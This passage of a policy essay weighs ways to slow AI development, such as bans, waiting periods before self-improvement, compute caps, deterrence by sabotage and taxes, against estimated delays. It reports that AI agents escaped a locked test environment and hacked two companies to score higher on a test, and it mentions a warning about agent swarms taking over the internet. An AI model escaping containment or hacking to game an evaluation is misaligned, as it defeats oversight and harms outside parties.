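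Even a temporary ban might never end. Bostrom compares the officials to a swimmer who intends to get in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the officials could decide it was too soon. If the people deciding were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own good reason to wait.

The opposite failure is a ban that collapses, which could cause the sudden jump it was meant to prevent. Suppose a ban stops large training runs, but the supply of chips keeps doubling every year and methods improve by 50 per cent a year. The effective compute available to a developer would then triple each year. If the ban ended after five years, a developer could immediately use 243 times as much effective compute as when it began, and society would have had no experience with the models in between.

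MIRI's treaty limits this build-up by restricting research and controlling the production of AI chips. Miotti's simpler proposal from June doesn't limit research. Drafters must therefore choose between a narrow ban, which risks a larger leap in AI capabilities if it fails, and a broad one, which requires more intrusion while it lasts.

### From stopping to pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without banning superintelligence. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening the curve of an epidemic, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. As a result, he writes, opponents attack things that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never appear.

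Support for slowing AI down grew after OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused OpenAI's model training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden".

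A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

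Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He argued that with today's models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

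On that argument, the value of a delay depends on its length and on what researchers learn during it. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, similarly distinguishes between the ability to restrain AI, progress in making it safe, and the ability to judge how dangerous it is in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A slowdown without the other two would only postpone the problem.

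### What a waiting period would do

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The law would let the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Testing and inspection slow the feedback loop only if officials use the results to block models, and a block can stop a generation of models altogether. Officials would have to make disputed judgements, because nobody has a reliable way to measure these risks. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block anyway in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that companies are worse placed to weigh the public's risks against their own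 benefits.

The speed limit would directly slow the loop in which AI models help build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei calls this "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

A simple example shows how the control rod would behave. Suppose AI does all the research, progress is proportional to the AI labour available, and capability doubles at a steady rate. A wait forces the company to use an older model, and the faster progress is, the further behind that model will be. If the old doubling time is *D*₀ and the wait is *w*, the new doubling time *D* satisfies

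*D* = *D*₀ × 2^(*w*/*D*)

| Length of wait | A one-year doubling time becomes | A one-month doubling time becomes | Growth in a year, in the one-month case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month | about 4,100 times |
| 14 days | 12.3 months | 1.3 months | about 650 times |
| 60 days | 13.3 months | 2 months | about 65 times |
| 90 days | 13.9 months | 2.4 months | about 33 times |

A 60-day wait is an attractive safety rule because it mainly slows fast progress. It hardly affects development that doubles every year, but it halves the pace of development that doubles every month.

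A 60-day wait doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. If the returns to research are above 1, each round of the loop may bring a bigger gain than the last, so doublings can still keep getting shorter. But the wait allows only about six rounds a year, so capability can no longer grow towards infinity by a fixed date.

Forecasts of the delay are modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a delay of about four months for superintelligence, but it uses the same group's model, so the two results aren't independent even though they agree closely. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already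 in use, which is only slightly behind.

Lifland also assumed that every small improvement would trigger the wait, but Amodei's rule covers only significantly better models. A company might therefore avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, unless the law required each model to be compared with one from several months earlier.

### Taking away the computers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would publish how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check these reports. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for such research. A 15 per cent cap would cut that amount by more than three-quarters, freeing the difference for customers and safety work.

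In the growth model, this lowers research effort, *R*, by reducing the number of AI researchers and the experiments they can run. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect that to be enough by itself, and want governments to spend the year negotiating something more durable.

A percentage cap weakens as companies buy chips. The company in the illustration would return to its old level of research once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold. A waiting period doesn't weaken this way. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post from two of the project's researchers, recommends combining the measures if politics allows, with the cap providing an immediate slowdown and the waiting period a longer-lasting one.

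### Do the companies mean it?

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the pretraining delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect.

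A six-week pause may use up much of a company's lead while barely slowing the field, which is the weakness of acting alone. Bostrom still finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

Critics with opposing views doubt Anthropic's motives. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit for compulsory testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a start-up. It applies less well to the waiting period, which restricts whichever company has the strongest new model, often Anthropic itself.

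The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that Anthropic wants a pause. Amodei has indeed written that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that it will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that leading this contest also requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

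Safety advocates had firmer grounds for suspicion in an earlier text, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, would have overridden some state laws, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The requirement to show imminence would be a serious obstacle, since the first year of an intelligence explosion can look much like a fizzle. Amodei's November outline is stronger because it includes licensed testers, an administrative process for blocking models, and freedom for states to go further in most areas.

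Companies that try to slow down together also risk being sued. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. A court may reject the claim, but cautious lawyers now have a reason to advise against even sensible coordination. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would remove the need for a private agreement.

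### Threatening sabotage

Deterrence would slow the race without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals would begin with spying and hidden sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.

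Sabotage would break the feedback loop from outside, and fear of it could stop a state from starting the loop. In the race game with a 4 per cent chance of disaster, a state that races alone expects 5.6 and one that joins in restraint gets 3. If sabotage left the racer with nothing, restraint would be the better choice once the chance of sabotage passed about 46 per cent.

The threat of attack doesn't require rivals to trust each other, which is its main advantage over a ban. But rivals must notice the project in time and know which activity to attack. Software improvements inside an ordinary data centre show few outward signs, and a self-improvement loop that finished in months would leave rivals little time to decide whether to act.

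Nuclear deterrence is simpler in both respects. A missile attack is hard to mistake for normal activity, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Deterring superintelligence would require a frightened government to strike first, relying on its spies, perhaps against another nuclear power. This kind of deterrence might reduce the risk from superintelligence but increase the risk of war. It also restrains only projects that someone else is able and willing to sabotage, so it does nothing about a superintelligence that the leading powers build together or choose to tolerate.

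### Making the prize smaller

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri treat the problem as one of incentives in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020). They model a contest in which every team pays for its research but only the winner collects the prize. Few teams enter because a serious attempt requires a large minimum effort. They recommend taxing AI and using government purchasing to reduce the reward for winning and increase the reward for cooperating.

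In a textbook contest, two companies compete for $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total research spending. Each does best by spending $25 billion. If a tax takes half the prize, the best amount to spend falls to $12.5 billion.

Lower spending slows the feedback loop but doesn't change the returns to research. In the earlier example where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, halving research effort throughout would delay divergence from about 14 months to 27, but the explosion would still happen. Taxes would also do little to discourage a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons, since it would be paying the tax to itself.

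Procurement can be more selective. A government could buy only from companies that accept inspections, or offer large contracts for AI that cures diseases but cannot redesign itself. However, Naudé and Dimitri found that an intermediate prize, for useful AI short of the final goal, attracts more competitors and makes someone more likely to reach that goal. Companies already earn such a prize by selling today's models. Contracts would therefore have to reward companies for keeping their AI short of the final goal, not just for making progress.

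### Preparing for stronger AI

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus more on what happens after a company builds a model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend most on human and organisational change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to reform institutions.

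Resilience measures aim to limit the harm stronger AI can do once it is out in the world, without interrupting the loop in which AI improves AI. For instance, software companies can fix flaws before AI agents exploit them, and hospitals can practise working without computers. These measures are useful even if no intelligence explosion happens, and they don't require China's agreement or a definition of superintelligence.

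They are weaker against a machine that improves faster than its surroundings can adapt. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If that is roughly right, a five-year repair programme would come too late. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence, so their strategy depends on institutions having enough time, which pacing would make more likely.

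### Is a few months enough?

Miotti thinks only prohibition would be enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His group has some support from legislators. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that bills in the United States and Britain seek a ban.

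Miotti argues that companies are poor judges of their own products. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding whether its models were too dangerous. The company had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of them. Outside testers and a government power to block models would address that problem, but not Miotti's main objection that a slower race still leads to a machine nobody may know how to control.

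The available estimates support him on the size of the delays, though all of them come from the AI Futures Project or its model:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

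Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants developers to pause now while governments try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China proved determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Bostrom's model, which Häggström treats as a case for rushing, also supports a longer delay than the waiting period would provide. If the risk today is 20 per cent and research halves it every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If the risk today is 5 per cent, the best delay is still seven months. A compute cap and a waiting period together might produce a delay close to some of these. The model supports a permanent ban only when the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

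Bostrom, however, wants developers to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn much more from AGI itself than from its weaker predecessors. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is sound if developers can pause at that point. In an intelligence explosion, the system researchers want to study may also build its successor, and a government that had not prepared would have little time to write rules or train inspectors.

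A late pause and a ban require some of the same preparations: evaluators inside the companies, audited records of how developers use their compute, and legal authority to stop a training run. Bostrom has doubts about prohibition, but he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were about equally advanced. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle, which is much easier than determining what a busy one is doing.
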